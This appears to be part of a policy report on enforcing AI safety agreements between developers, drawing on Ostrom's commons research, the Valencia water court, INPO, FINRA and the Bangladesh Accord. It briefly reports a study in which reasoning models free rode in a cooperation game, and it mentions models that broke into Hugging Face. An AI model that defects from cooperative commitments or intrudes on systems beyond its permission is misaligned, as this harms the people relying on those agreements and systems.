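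Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used language models instead of students in a game much like the one from 2006, where players chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Some conventional models cooperated well, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 tended to free ride. Those models are now old, and a model's choices in a game are poor evidence of how the company that made it would behave. The result would matter more if developers let AI agents negotiate or monitor agreements for them.

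The most obvious difference between the laboratory and the industry is the amount of money involved. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, students earned an average of 34 dollars for about two hours, including 12.50 for turning up. A student who pays a dollar to punish a cheat may do it for the satisfaction. Nobody knows whether a board would spend a hundred million dollars for the same reason. The drop in promise-keeping when students had more tokens is a reason to be cautious about applying these results to larger sums.

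Companies also make decisions in groups. In a review of many experiments, Wildschut and colleagues (2003) found that groups usually compete harder with each other than individuals do. But Auerswald and colleagues (2018) found that small teams in a contribution game with punishment gave more than individuals and punished less. It isn't safe to assume that a company will behave better or worse than an individual student in an experiment.

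Organisations probably differ from the students in these experiments more in their lawyers and secrecy than in their greed. The students could not dispute what a contribution was, redefine a token or claim that the computer had measured it wrongly. B can do all of these things. Google and OpenAI, for example, argued over which models their promises covered. Findings that depend on shame and anger may therefore apply poorly to organisations, while those that depend on incentives, such as the effects of an unknown threshold or a cheap hearing, are more likely to hold.

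A, B and C could test some of this before they sign anything by staging a mock dispute over an old model, with their own lawyers and engineers, a real evaluator and a deadline of a few weeks. The exercise would show which records each company refuses to hand over and which words in the checkpoint its lawyers challenge first, though it would not reproduce the pressure of a race.

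## Field studies of polycentric governance

Farmers who share a canal may have to deal with one another for life, whereas students in an experiment play together for an hour or two. Some of these farming communities have enforced their own rules for centuries. Much of the research on them belongs to the study of polycentric governance, in which several formally independent decision-making centres make rules and take account of one another. AI safety is already a little like this, since developers, evaluators, standards bodies and governments all make rules and nobody is in charge overall.

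### From American cities to shared water

The idea of polycentric governance comes from a debate about local government in American metropolitan areas. A metropolitan area had no government of its own, only a mixture of federal and state agencies, counties, cities and special districts. Reformers saw this as "organized chaos" and wanted larger units, ideally under one dominant centre. *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961) nicknamed such a centre "Gargantua" and proposed treating the many agencies as a polycentric system instead. Such a system differs from decentralisation, where a central government lends power to local bodies and can take it back.

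The Ostrom of that article was Vincent, whose wife, Elinor Ostrom, later ran the experiments on promises and fines. In the 1970s she and her colleagues studied the police in American cities. Ostrom (2010) recalls in *Beyond Markets and States* that areas with both large and small police services could get economies of scale where these existed and avoid the drawbacks of size elsewhere. The same may be true of AI evaluation. A small team might be best at judging biological risks, while a large shared body could run the secure computers that every team needs.

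Ostrom then turned to common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water, which many people share and where each person's use leaves less for the others. In *Governing the commons*, Ostrom (1990) described communities that had protected such resources themselves, some for hundreds of years, although many scholars thought that only a government or a private owner could do so. In her 2009 Nobel lecture, she added large studies of irrigation in Nepal and forests around the world, which challenged the presumption that governments always do better than users.

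### Eight design principles

Ostrom found that the detailed rules varied widely from place to place, but that the long-lived systems had certain features in common:

1. Clear boundaries show who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and what users take matches what they contribute.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
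5. Rule-breakers face graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with the gravity and repetition of the offence.
6. Users and officials can quickly reach a cheap, local place to settle conflicts.
7. Outside governments don't challenge the users' right to organise.
8. In larger systems, several nested layers of organisation share the work.

She called the list speculative and did not claim that every item was necessary. She had also picked her cases because they had lasted, so they couldn't show whether failed communities had lacked these features.

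Of the features these communities shared, monitoring bears most directly on pledges. Reputation mattered a great deal in these villages, and people valued keeping their word, but all the lasting communities still spent time or money on watching one another. If neighbours who expected their grandchildren to farm side by side needed monitoring, companies racing each other probably need it too.

Three Japanese villages that shared mountain land used graduated sanctions. Most villages hired "detectives" to patrol on horseback. A detective could deal with an occasional offence by demanding cash and sake. The village also kept the illegal harvest and charged a fine for returning the offender's tools and horses. The fine was higher for more serious offences and lower if the offender made amends quickly. The most severe sanctions were ostracism and banishment.

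In one incident a detective caught thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles before the official opening day. They needed the poles to save their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late. The village fined them, but the fine was a donation to the school. B's complaint about the faulty test is similar. A mild penalty can uphold a rule without treating an honest objector as a cheat, provided the objector then uses the proper channel to change the rule.

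### The water court of Valencia

Near Valencia, farmers divide the River Turia among several canals. During the usual low-water periods, they take turns, and each takes as much water as the crops need without wasting any. The next farmer is normally waiting close by and sees what the one ahead is doing. The farmers on each canal elect a chief executive, called a syndic, every two or three years. The syndic must farm land on that canal, oversees the paid guards who patrol it, and can lose the job for dividing the water unfairly.

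The syndics also form the Tribunal de las Aguas, or water court, which meets every Thursday at a door of the city's cathedral. According to Tribunal de las Aguas' *Operation*, a case goes like this:

1. A guard summons the accused to the next Thursday session.
2. The guard or the injured farmer states the complaint aloud, and the accused replies. There are no lawyers or written pleadings.
3. Either side may propose witnesses or an inspection of the site.
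4. The syndic of the canal involved withdraws from the deliberations. If the accused farms on one bank of the river, syndics from the opposite bank propose the sentence.
5. The court rules at once, and nobody can appeal. The canal's rules set the penalty, and its syndic carries out the sentence.

The court deals with offences committed since the previous Thursday, and an absent defendant can delay a case by at most 21 days, as the Tribunal de las Aguas explains elsewhere. The judges are unpaid, and the accused pays only the travel costs of the guard or bailiff, besides any penalty and damages. The court also receives public money. The regional government, the Generalitat Valenciana (2025), granted it 130,000 euros for that year's running costs and publicity.

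A safety agreement could adopt the rule that a judge connected to the case stands aside, although A, B and C have no disinterested member to serve as a replacement. It could only partly match the syndics' speed, which is possible because a flooded field is easy to inspect and the syndics understand irrigation as well as the parties do. A panel examining B's training records would need outside experts and secure access before its first hearing, so the parties would have to arrange both in advance.

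### What offenders actually paid

The court records only a few details of each case, so the best evidence on fines comes from similar communities elsewhere in eastern Spain. In Castellón, surviving books list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. The rules allowed high fines, but offenders usually paid "a few pennies at the most". Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Ostrom estimated that farmers took water illegally on less than 1 per cent of the occasions when they could have. Even if the guards missed three thefts for each one they recorded, compliance was high.

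Donna and Espín-Sánchez (2019), in *Water Theft As Social Insurance*, studied 282 trials in the town of Mula between 1851 and 1948, of which 62 per cent ended in conviction. The average fine was 5 pesetas, about a day's wage, and the normal maximum was 25, or a week's wage. Offenders also paid for the water. In 1906 the judges fined a group of first offenders 2 pesetas each and warned them that the next fine would be larger. Fines exceeded the maximum in two cases. A miller who stole twice in a week paid 50 pesetas, and five wealthy men who plotted to block the main canal and cheat at the water auction paid 65 each on average.

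Repeat offenders paid higher fines, though only seven cases involved one. Donna and Espín-Sánchez argue that a small first fine deterred theft because a farmer had only one chance to steal at that price, and the chance might be worth much more in a later drought. They also think that some poor farmers stole knowing they would be caught, because the fine cost less than losing their trees. They regard this as a merit of the system, because it gave farmers who could not borrow a kind of insurance.

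In a safety agreement, the first penalty for training past a checkpoint has to be heavy. If an organisation knows that its first breach will cost only a modest sum, it can save that breach for when extra training is worth most. Graduated sanctions, which start with a light penalty, are therefore better suited to late reports and incomplete records.

These communities also had more help from the state than their reputation for self-government suggests. In 1250 a king of Aragon confirmed that Valencia's irrigators could impose their customary penalties, and Mula's rules later became part of Spanish law. Historians dispute other parts of Ostrom's account. Donna and Espín-Sánchez cite research by Samuel Garrido that found Spain's irrigation communities do not meet all eight of her principles.

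### A review of 91 studies

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, 2010) checked Ostrom's design principles against 91 studies published after her book. Two people scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive) and took the lower score if they disagreed. The average score was 3.73. Nine abstract studies averaged 2.33. Much of the criticism was therefore theoretical.

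They also coded 77 individual cases for whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. Many cases lacked information on some principles. The table shows success rates calculated from their counts for six features.

| Feature | Cases with usable data | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear definition of who may use the resource | 63 | 79% | 8% |
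| Monitors exist | 63 | 76% | 14% |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 38 | 96% | 20% |
| Graduated sanctions | 36 | 65% | 25% |
| Cheap, local conflict resolution | 42 | 76% | 25% |
| Nested layers of organisation | 51 | 68% | 36% |

Accountable monitors had the strongest support of the principles, with almost twelve supportive cases for every unsupportive one. Nested organisation had the weakest, at two to one, and was the only principle that was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Conflict resolution had fairly strong support, but only eight cases lacked it, so its figures could easily change.

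None of this proves that the principles cause success. A researcher who knows that a community has thrived may describe its rules more generously, and Cox and colleagues relied on the judgments in the original studies. Cox and colleagues also worked at Indiana University, as Ostrom did, so a second review by outsiders would be useful. Outcomes can also affect governance. One study of 95 Indian forests associated guards with worse forest condition, probably because villagers hired them after the forest had deteriorated.

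Individual cases in the review are more useful for designing an agreement. In one Nepalese forest, the households that used it paid and supervised the guards. In another, local authorities paid the guards, users didn't supervise them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study. In Maharashtra in India, three communities had graduated penalties on paper, but only the successful one applied them strictly. Dissenters argued that communities with strong social ties don't need sanctions and shouldn't use them as a substitute for those ties, but rival developers have few such ties.

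### When two centres disagree

Independent centres can clash when their mandates overlap. A private evaluator, California's Attorney General and the European AI Office could all examine the same release by B and reach contradictory conclusions. If B can choose the forum, it will choose the one most likely to favour it, and forums that depend on B's fees have a reason to treat it more favourably.

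A simple calculation shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an evaluator passes 20 per cent of dangerous models and fails 10 per cent of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous model gets through | Safe model has to stop |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, whose result is final | 20% | 10% |
| Three evaluators, and one pass is enough | 49% | 0.1% |
| Three evaluators, and all must pass the model | 0.8% | 27% |
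| Three evaluators, and the majority decides | 10% | 3% |

The percentages are invented and assume that the evaluators' mistakes are independent. Three evaluators who rely on the same faulty test will tend to be wrong together. Still, letting B try evaluators until one passes the model more than doubles the risk from a dangerous model, and adding evaluators increases that risk further. A majority vote reduces both kinds of error but costs three times as much.

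If evaluator X clears B's model and evaluator Y fails it, their results may not conflict. X may have tested the model with its safeguards on and Y with them off, or Y may have tested a later version. Mengesha notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so organisations don't have to argue about terms in a crisis. Evaluators need at least a common form that states the model version, which safeguards were on, and how hard they tried to bring out the capability being tested.

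If the conflict is real, the parties could use one of three remedies or combine them.

Under mutual recognition, evaluators X and Y agree to accept each other's results. If they accept every result, B, the organisation being evaluated, will go to the more lenient evaluator first and use that pass to satisfy the other. It is safer for them to accept failures automatically, but to accept a pass only if the test met a common minimum standard. B should also have to register every evaluation in advance so that it can't hide failures.

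An agreement can set priority by specifying whose result counts. It is better to assign priority by subject, so that evaluator Y's result prevails on cyber capability and evaluator X's on biology. If priority went to whoever ruled first, B would hurry to X while A complained to Y. Valencia divides authority by subject. Its water court alone judges offences, while a public Water Commissioner settles questions between the court and a separate canal, the Moncada. Where two evaluators are equally qualified, they could draw lots. The irrigation court in Murcia used to put the names of all eligible officials into bowls each year and draw new judges every month.

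A shared appeal body is a small panel that compares the two tests, orders a third if necessary, and issues a ruling that binds X, Y and B. Irrigation communities in New Mexico have long taken disputes with one another to outside courts, and Cox and colleagues report that agreements more than a century old still govern how some of them share water. The panel adds a centre above the others, but the system stays polycentric if the panel hears only conflicts between those centres and does not intervene in ordinary testing.

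For B's model, it makes sense to compare the test conditions first, then apply the priority rule, and appeal only if real doubt remains. The short provisional stop on training would apply in the meantime.

### From farmers to developers

People who overuse a commons damage their own livelihood. In Valencia, farmers who steal irrigation water also harm their neighbours, who can complain to the weekly water court. A developer that trains a dangerous model puts the risk mainly on people who have no part in the agreement and may never hear of the breach. Valencia's guards answer to the water users, who are also the people theft would hurt. AI evaluators who answered only to developers would answer to the people who create the risk, so a closer equivalent would give the public or a regulator some say in appointing and dismissing evaluators.

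The communities were also stable and fairly equal. Most of the Valencian farms were smaller than a hectare, and stealing water could not make any farmer permanently dominant. AI developers, by contrast, are few and rich, and any of them may hope that one breakthrough will decide the competition.

Leaving an AI safety agreement also differs from leaving an irrigation system. In a blog post on irrigated farming around Valencia, Peter Levine, a scholar of civic life, observes that farmers who leave benefit individually while the shared system vanishes. But a farmer who leaves gives up the water, while a developer that leaves an agreement keeps its computers and can train faster than before.

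Recent papers nevertheless make a case for several centres. Mengesha does not use the word polycentric, but argues that a good response to an AI failure needs governments, infrastructure operators, developers and cloud providers, and that no single actor has authority over them all. If each plans alone, their plans may duplicate one another, conflict or leave gaps. Mengesha suggests shared procedures and permanent venues, which we should judge by whether they improve on the present lack of coordination rather than by whether they guarantee success.

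*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Ostrom's principles to AI more explicitly. It combines them with evolutionary theory, in which competition within a group may favour selfish behaviour while competition between groups often favours cooperation. However, the paper is mainly about AI agents working inside firms and does not test agreements between developers. Among developers, competition between groups could instead undermine safety, since the group that wins customers may be the one with the weakest safety rules.

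The main objection to polycentric governance is that no single centre can stop a determined defector. Defenders can reply that the defector would have to satisfy regulators in several countries, and that insurers and customers could also penalise it. But each of them may leave the burden of acting to the others.

Valencia's water court has faced a small version of this problem. It can try people from outside the irrigation communities who damage the canals, and convict them if they ignore its summons. The victim can then sue in the civil courts and use the conviction as evidence. A, B and C could similarly let evaluators and a quick panel handle ordinary disputes, and send any refusal to obey straight to arbitration.

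## Industry bodies that discipline their own members

Some industries have set up a self-regulatory organisation, a body that the industry runs or funds to set rules for its members and discipline them. Companies in the same industry have weaker reasons to discipline one another than farmers on a shared canal, who lose water when another farmer steals it. This is because the companies are rivals and the victims of a breach are often outsiders.

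Four American schemes differ widely in how severely they can punish a member. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began with detailed rules but no working penalties. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants and embarrasses the executives of those that perform badly. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) can put a stockbroker out of business. New York's Diamond Dealers Club settles disputes between gem traders and publicly names those who refuse to pay.

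| Body | Who inspects? | Who judges? | Main sanction | Outside power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2002 | Each company, itself | The association's board of industry executives | Loss of membership, on paper | None behind the programme's own rules |
| INPO | INPO staff and specialists from other utilities | INPO, through a confidential rating | Embarrassment and dearer insurance | The nuclear regulator can close a plant |
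| FINRA | FINRA's examiners | A hearing panel, then an appeal council | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Federal law requires membership; a government agency and the courts review penalties |
| Diamond Dealers Club | Nobody; an injured trader complains | Arbitrators who are fellow dealers | Publicity and exclusion | Courts can enforce an award |

### Responsible Care, with and without inspectors

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 its American trade association created the Responsible Care programme and required every member to adopt it.

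*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets. One code asked for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving a figure, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to remove persistent offenders, but it had not expelled any.

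King and Lenox tested the programme on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using the toxic emissions that the plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity. A pound of a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a relatively benign one.
2. For each narrow sector and year, they predicted a plant's emissions E from its size s, using the curve E = α + β₁s + β₂s². The gap between actual and predicted emissions gave the plant's score.
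3. They averaged the scores of each firm's plants and measured how the average changed from year to year.
4. They compared members with non-members, allowing for differences such as size and how well known the firm was. (They measured fame by asking business students which names they recognised.)

Firms that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members when the programme began. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, partly because few firms joined or left during those years. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme, while non-members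 began to improve faster.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, argue that these results are hard to interpret because firms chose whether to join. A firm that found pollution difficult to cut might join to get help, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. A firm that already planned to clean up might join to get credit, which would make the programme look more effective. To correct for this, they predicted membership partly from conditions at a firm's other plants. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might push the whole company to join without directly affecting pollution at its plant in Louisiana. They still found no reduction in pollution from membership, and they later estimated an increase of about 16 per cent relative to comparable plants.

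By contrast, membership appeared to reduce accidents, although the estimates vary widely. The estimated reduction was about three accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69 per cent, on one method and 0.66 on another. Perhaps members took the advice on accidents because an explosion destroys the firm's own plant, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, A, B and C could probably share advice on preventing the theft of their models without needing penalties. A duty to stop training is more like pollution control, since the developer bears the cost and outsiders get most of the benefit.

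The programme may also have protected the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one firm's accident did less harm to other chemical firms after the programme began. That could be because safety really improved. But King and Lenox point out that an association can protect its members by influencing public perceptions instead of fixing the underlying problem, which a fishing community cannot do when its fish run out.

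The association eventually brought in outside inspectors. Its vice-president told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, alongside a new security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 every member needed independent certification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* cites a federal report that credits King and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

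There is little evidence that certification helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. Neither result proves that the effect was zero. One possible reason for these findings is that certifiers check whether a company has a sound system for managing pollution, and a plant can have such a system and still pollute heavily.

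The association, now the American Chemistry Council, says its members' worker safety record in 2024 was almost three times better than the chemical industry's overall. However, the members differ from other chemical firms in size and in what they make, so the comparison is weak evidence of the programme's effect. The White House Accord resembles the later version of Responsible Care because it adds an outside auditor but no penalty for ignoring the auditor.

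### INPO and the Peach Bottom shutdown

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO sends teams to each plant and rates it from 1 (best) to 5. The ratings are not public, but the utilities' chief executives learn one another's at a yearly meeting. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating can also cost a utility money.

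The best-known test of this system was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Austin (1988), the president of the utility that ran it, forwarded to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a letter in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history:

- **December 1984:** INPO found that performance was declining and told the utility's chief executive.
- **December 1985:** INPO gave the plant its lowest rating. On 3 January 1986 Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low".
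- **April 1986:** Pate met the chief executive privately to express concern about a mistake with the reactor's control rods.
- **October 1986:** The rating rose slightly, to 4.
- **31 March 1987:** The NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators had slept on duty.
- **September 1987:** INPO gave the plant its lowest rating again and found many of the same problems.

For 27 months before the shutdown, INPO had the right diagnosis but could not make the utility act on it. The NRC had the power to act but was slow too. It had criticised the plant's management in June 1986, and its chairman had met the chief executive that November. New evidence prompted the shutdown order. Stello (1988) reports in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that the NRC received information about the operators in March 1987, confirmed it and issued the order the same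 month. Pate's account first mentions sleeping operators at that point, so INPO's inspectors seem to have noticed the bad attitudes but not the worst conduct.

The utility continued to resist after the shutdown. In December 1987 it refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation, and gave them up only after Pate insisted. Interviews from the investigation described rubber-band fights in the control room and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. INPO then bypassed the chief executive, went to a committee of the board, and asked for its letter to be made public. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019) records that Austin resigned in February 1988.

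Meanwhile the NRC fined the utility, and in a letter to a state official, the NRC (1988) agreed that the fine was the largest ever for a utility it licensed. Its chairman, Zech (1988), promised that the plant would not restart until the commission was satisfied about safety. A memorandum filed with Stello's paper shows that in March 1989 the plant was still preparing to restart. By then the utility had replaced managers at every level up to the chief executive, and about half of the new managers came from outside.

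INPO probably created much of the pressure for new management, since in its letter it blamed the company's leaders while the company was blaming its operators. But the company had dismissed similar criticism for years while the plant was earning money. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whom King and Lenox quote, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Of the AI texts, only the European Union's code of practice has a comparable regulator behind it.

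Two features of INPO would be hard for AI developers to copy. Utilities can lend one another inspectors because regulation limits competition between them, whereas one AI developer's engineers could not inspect another developer without learning its secrets. Utilities also expected that one bad accident might close everybody's plants. AI developers may fear a public backlash in the same way, but a developer that expects to win the race has less reason to fear one.

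### FINRA and the Alpine ruling

FINRA writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. An expelled firm therefore has to close its brokerage business, whereas a chemical company that left its association could keep making chemicals.

A contested case normally takes this path:

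1. FINRA's staff investigate after an inspection, a customer's complaint or a tip. A firm that refuses to hand over its records risks expulsion for that alone.
2. If the firm does not settle, the enforcement staff file a complaint. A panel decides the case, usually made up of a hearing officer employed by FINRA and two people from the industry.
3. Either side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee with industry and public members.
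4. The firm can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA, to review the result. The SEC can cancel or reduce a penalty but cannot increase it.
5. The firm can appeal from the SEC to a federal court.

A, B and C could borrow much of this. The investigators are separate from the judges, the accused firm must produce its records, and somebody outside the industry makes the final decision. But a determined firm can take years to use up its appeals.

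FINRA also has a faster procedure for urgent cases, which led to the Alpine ruling. In 2022 a hearing panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, for misconduct that included charging customers a $5,000 monthly fee. While Alpine's appeal within FINRA was open, FINRA began an expedited case, alleging that Alpine had disobeyed an order to stop some of the same conduct. If Alpine had lost that case, it could have been expelled before the SEC reviewed the matter.

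Alpine sued, and in November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled partly in its favour. The court reasoned that expulsion would probably destroy the firm before the SEC could review the decision. That would give a private body the final say over a power delegated by the government, which the Constitution probably forbids. The court therefore barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or the deadline for requesting a review had passed.

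The ruling was preliminary and concerned only expulsion under the expedited procedure. The court let FINRA continue its hearing and refused to halt the case over Alpine's other complaints, such as how FINRA appoints its hearing officers. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal. That month, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it upheld the role of a private company that helps run a telephone subsidy fund, because the government agency kept control of the decisions.

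If Congress required developers to join a safety body, that body would probably need a government agency to approve an expulsion before it took effect. B might then keep training for months while the agency reviewed the case. A short provisional halt to training would do B less permanent damage than expulsion, so it should be easier to defend in court, but a developer in a close race would argue that losing a month also does permanent damage. The safest design would let the agency itself order the halt within days of the private body's request.

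This affects the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founders first wanted federal oversight but now plan to do without it. Because companies would have no legal duty to join, the body would avoid the Alpine problem, but expulsion would be a much weaker threat.

### How diamond dealers make each other pay

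New York's Diamond Dealers Club resolves disputes between its members and disciplines them without a regulator. Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes how this works. Members often sell valuable stones on credit, with a handshake instead of a written contract. When they join, they agree to bring disputes over diamond deals to the club, which first tries to get the parties to settle. If that fails, the club sends the case to arbitrators who are dealers themselves. It can punish a member who goes to court instead.

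The dealers could use ordinary courts but preferred their own. Ordinary courts were slow and reluctant to compensate a dealer for the profitable deals he missed while someone else held his money. Fellow dealers knew the trade well enough to estimate that loss.

The club keeps an award confidential as long as the loser pays. If he doesn't pay, it posts his name in the trading hall and informs diamond exchanges in other countries, and few dealers anywhere will then trust him with stones. The winner can also ask a court to enforce the award. The club's role is close to that of the judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model, who cannot compel anyone to pay but keeps a record of those who refuse. The club's system is also much better documented than that of the Champagne fairs.

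A, B and C could copy the dealers' confidentiality rule. If the tribunal found B in breach, it would keep the ruling private while B carried out the remedy, and publish it if B refused. B would then have a reason to comply early, and its trade secrets would be safer. However, the rule suits private debts, where the only victim is the creditor. If B's model has endangered the public, the tribunal should tell the authorities at once and keep only the technical details private.

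The dealers' main sanction would be harder to copy because developers trade little with one another. Dealers have to trade with each other nearly every day, and many share family or religious ties.

### State-licensed inspectors for AI

Some recent proposals for AI would have private bodies inspect developers and the government supervise those bodies. The most detailed is *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Under this proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies, and each would write its own safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer could choose one of these bodies or none. If it met that body's standards, it would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models.

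A private body could punish a developer that broke the rules by withdrawing that protection. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. It would also not cover harm that a developer causes directly, so OpenAI would still have faced claims over the models that broke into Hugging Face. A developer could simply leave and return to ordinary liability. The law would need to specify whether it keeps its protection for models it has already released. If it does, B could earn a certificate, release its model and then leave without losing protection for that model.

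If developers can choose among several bodies, many may choose the most lenient. Ball would deter this through collective punishment: if a body negligently ignores breaches, the commission can revoke its licence, and all its clients lose their protection, including the careful ones. Suppose developer A would save 2 million dollars a year by using the lenient body, and the protection is worth 50 million. A should avoid that body if it sees more than a 4 per cent chance each year that the body will lose its licence over another client's breaches.

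Ball calls revoking a body's licence "a blunt instrument", and it may be too drastic to use. If one body certified every large developer, the commission would hesitate to revoke its licence, because doing so would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once. A and B might therefore feel safest in the same lenient body. Limiting how many leading developers one body may certify would keep the threat of revocation believable.

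How strongly the threat of losing the protection deters a developer also depends on what the developer could lose in court. If B trains a dangerous model but does not release it, no user can misuse it, so losing the protection would matter little to B. The scheme therefore suits duties about released models much better than a rule about when to stop training. If Congress adopted the scheme, a developer might also raise Alpine's objection when a private body withdrew its protection, although losing a defence in court is much less drastic than losing the right to do business.

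California has adopted parts of this approach. In 2026 it passed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. As Random Lengths News describes them, both laws cover who inspects and how far outsiders can trust the inspectors, so someone else must still decide what happens to a developer after a bad report.

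On 18 November the governor published recommendations that go further. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and release, and be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. Private inspectors would follow the state's rules, whereas under Ball's scheme they write their own. One of the governor's advisers was Gillian Hadfield, whose earlier work on competing private regulators was one of Ball's main inspirations. Ball's version can adapt faster, but California's makes it harder for B to choose an easy standard. The state legislature may not adopt the recommendations.

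### Public backing and the risk of capture

A government can give a private body powers that its members would probably never grant it in a contract. It can make membership compulsory, as with FINRA, so that a developer cannot escape a penalty by resigning. It can also let the body force a company to produce its records, or close a site during an investigation. Government involvement also protects an accused developer, who can appeal from a panel that includes people from rival companies to an agency with no commercial interest. This would be valuable in an industry with so few firms, because almost anyone with the experience to judge a case will have worked for the accused developer or a competitor.

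The corresponding danger is capture, in which a supervisor comes to serve the industry it supervises. A purely private body faces this risk from the start. Public backing can make the result worse, because courts and customers then treat a captured body's certificates as official. In Ball's scheme, a worthless certificate would also take away some victims' right to compensation.

Capture can happen without bribery, because the people who understand a technical industry often have similar careers and trust one another. In the Peach Bottom case, a Pennsylvania utility commissioner complained that the NRC's chairman and several of the utility's leaders were all former admirals of the nuclear navy. The NRC had just imposed its largest fine on a utility, so there is little sign that this connection made it lenient, but the connection gave critics a reason to doubt the decision.

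AI has an even smaller pool of experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, argues that the state needs a stronger supply of independent evaluation. The report's contributors show why that is difficult. Since working on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, and Ball, an adviser, has joined OpenAI. Neither move suggests that their advice was biased. A verification body that barred everyone with ties to a developer would struggle to hire people who could understand B's training records.

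Ball suggests making the staff of private bodies sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who have recently worked in the industry off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from that group. Under these rules, a developer still chooses its inspector and can take its business elsewhere. A stronger safeguard would be for the state to assign a qualified inspector to each developer and pay for the work from a levy on all developers. This would end the competition between inspectors that Ball values, but it would also stop developers from dismissing an inspector for finding a breach.

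## The Bangladesh Accord and its arbitrations

In 2013 clothing brands and trade unions signed the Bangladesh Accord, a safety contract that let the unions take a brand to arbitration, so enforcement didn't depend on an industry body or a regulator. The unions did so twice, which makes the Accord a rare example of a safety agreement between many organisations whose legal enforcement has been tested.

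### From Rana Plaza to a contract

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed five garment factories, collapsed and killed at least 1,134 people. Dunning (2018), in *The Bangladesh Accord*, recounts that an official had ordered the building closed the day before because of cracks in its columns, but the factories' managers called the workers in anyway. (Dunning, a barrister, later sat on the tribunal in both arbitrations.)

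Within about three weeks, two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, had signed the agreement with the first brands. They moved quickly partly because campaigners and unions had been negotiating a similar memorandum for years. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, one of the groups involved, Gap helped write that memorandum and then refused to sign it in October 2012. A, B and C could likewise draft their dispute clause before an accident makes everyone willing to sign one.

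About 220 companies eventually joined the Bangladesh Accord, but most of the large American brands did not, because they feared lawsuits at home. Many of them formed the rival Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose contract had no procedure for disputes. The right to bring claims therefore probably deterred some companies from joining the Accord. Many leading AI developers are also American, and their lawyers would probably raise the same objection.

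### The duties of brands, unions and factories

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) required each brand to make its supplier factories accept inspections and complete repairs by fixed deadlines. Each brand also had to agree prices that let the factories afford the repairs, or find the money another way, such as by lending it. The brands paid for the programme in proportion to their production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each.

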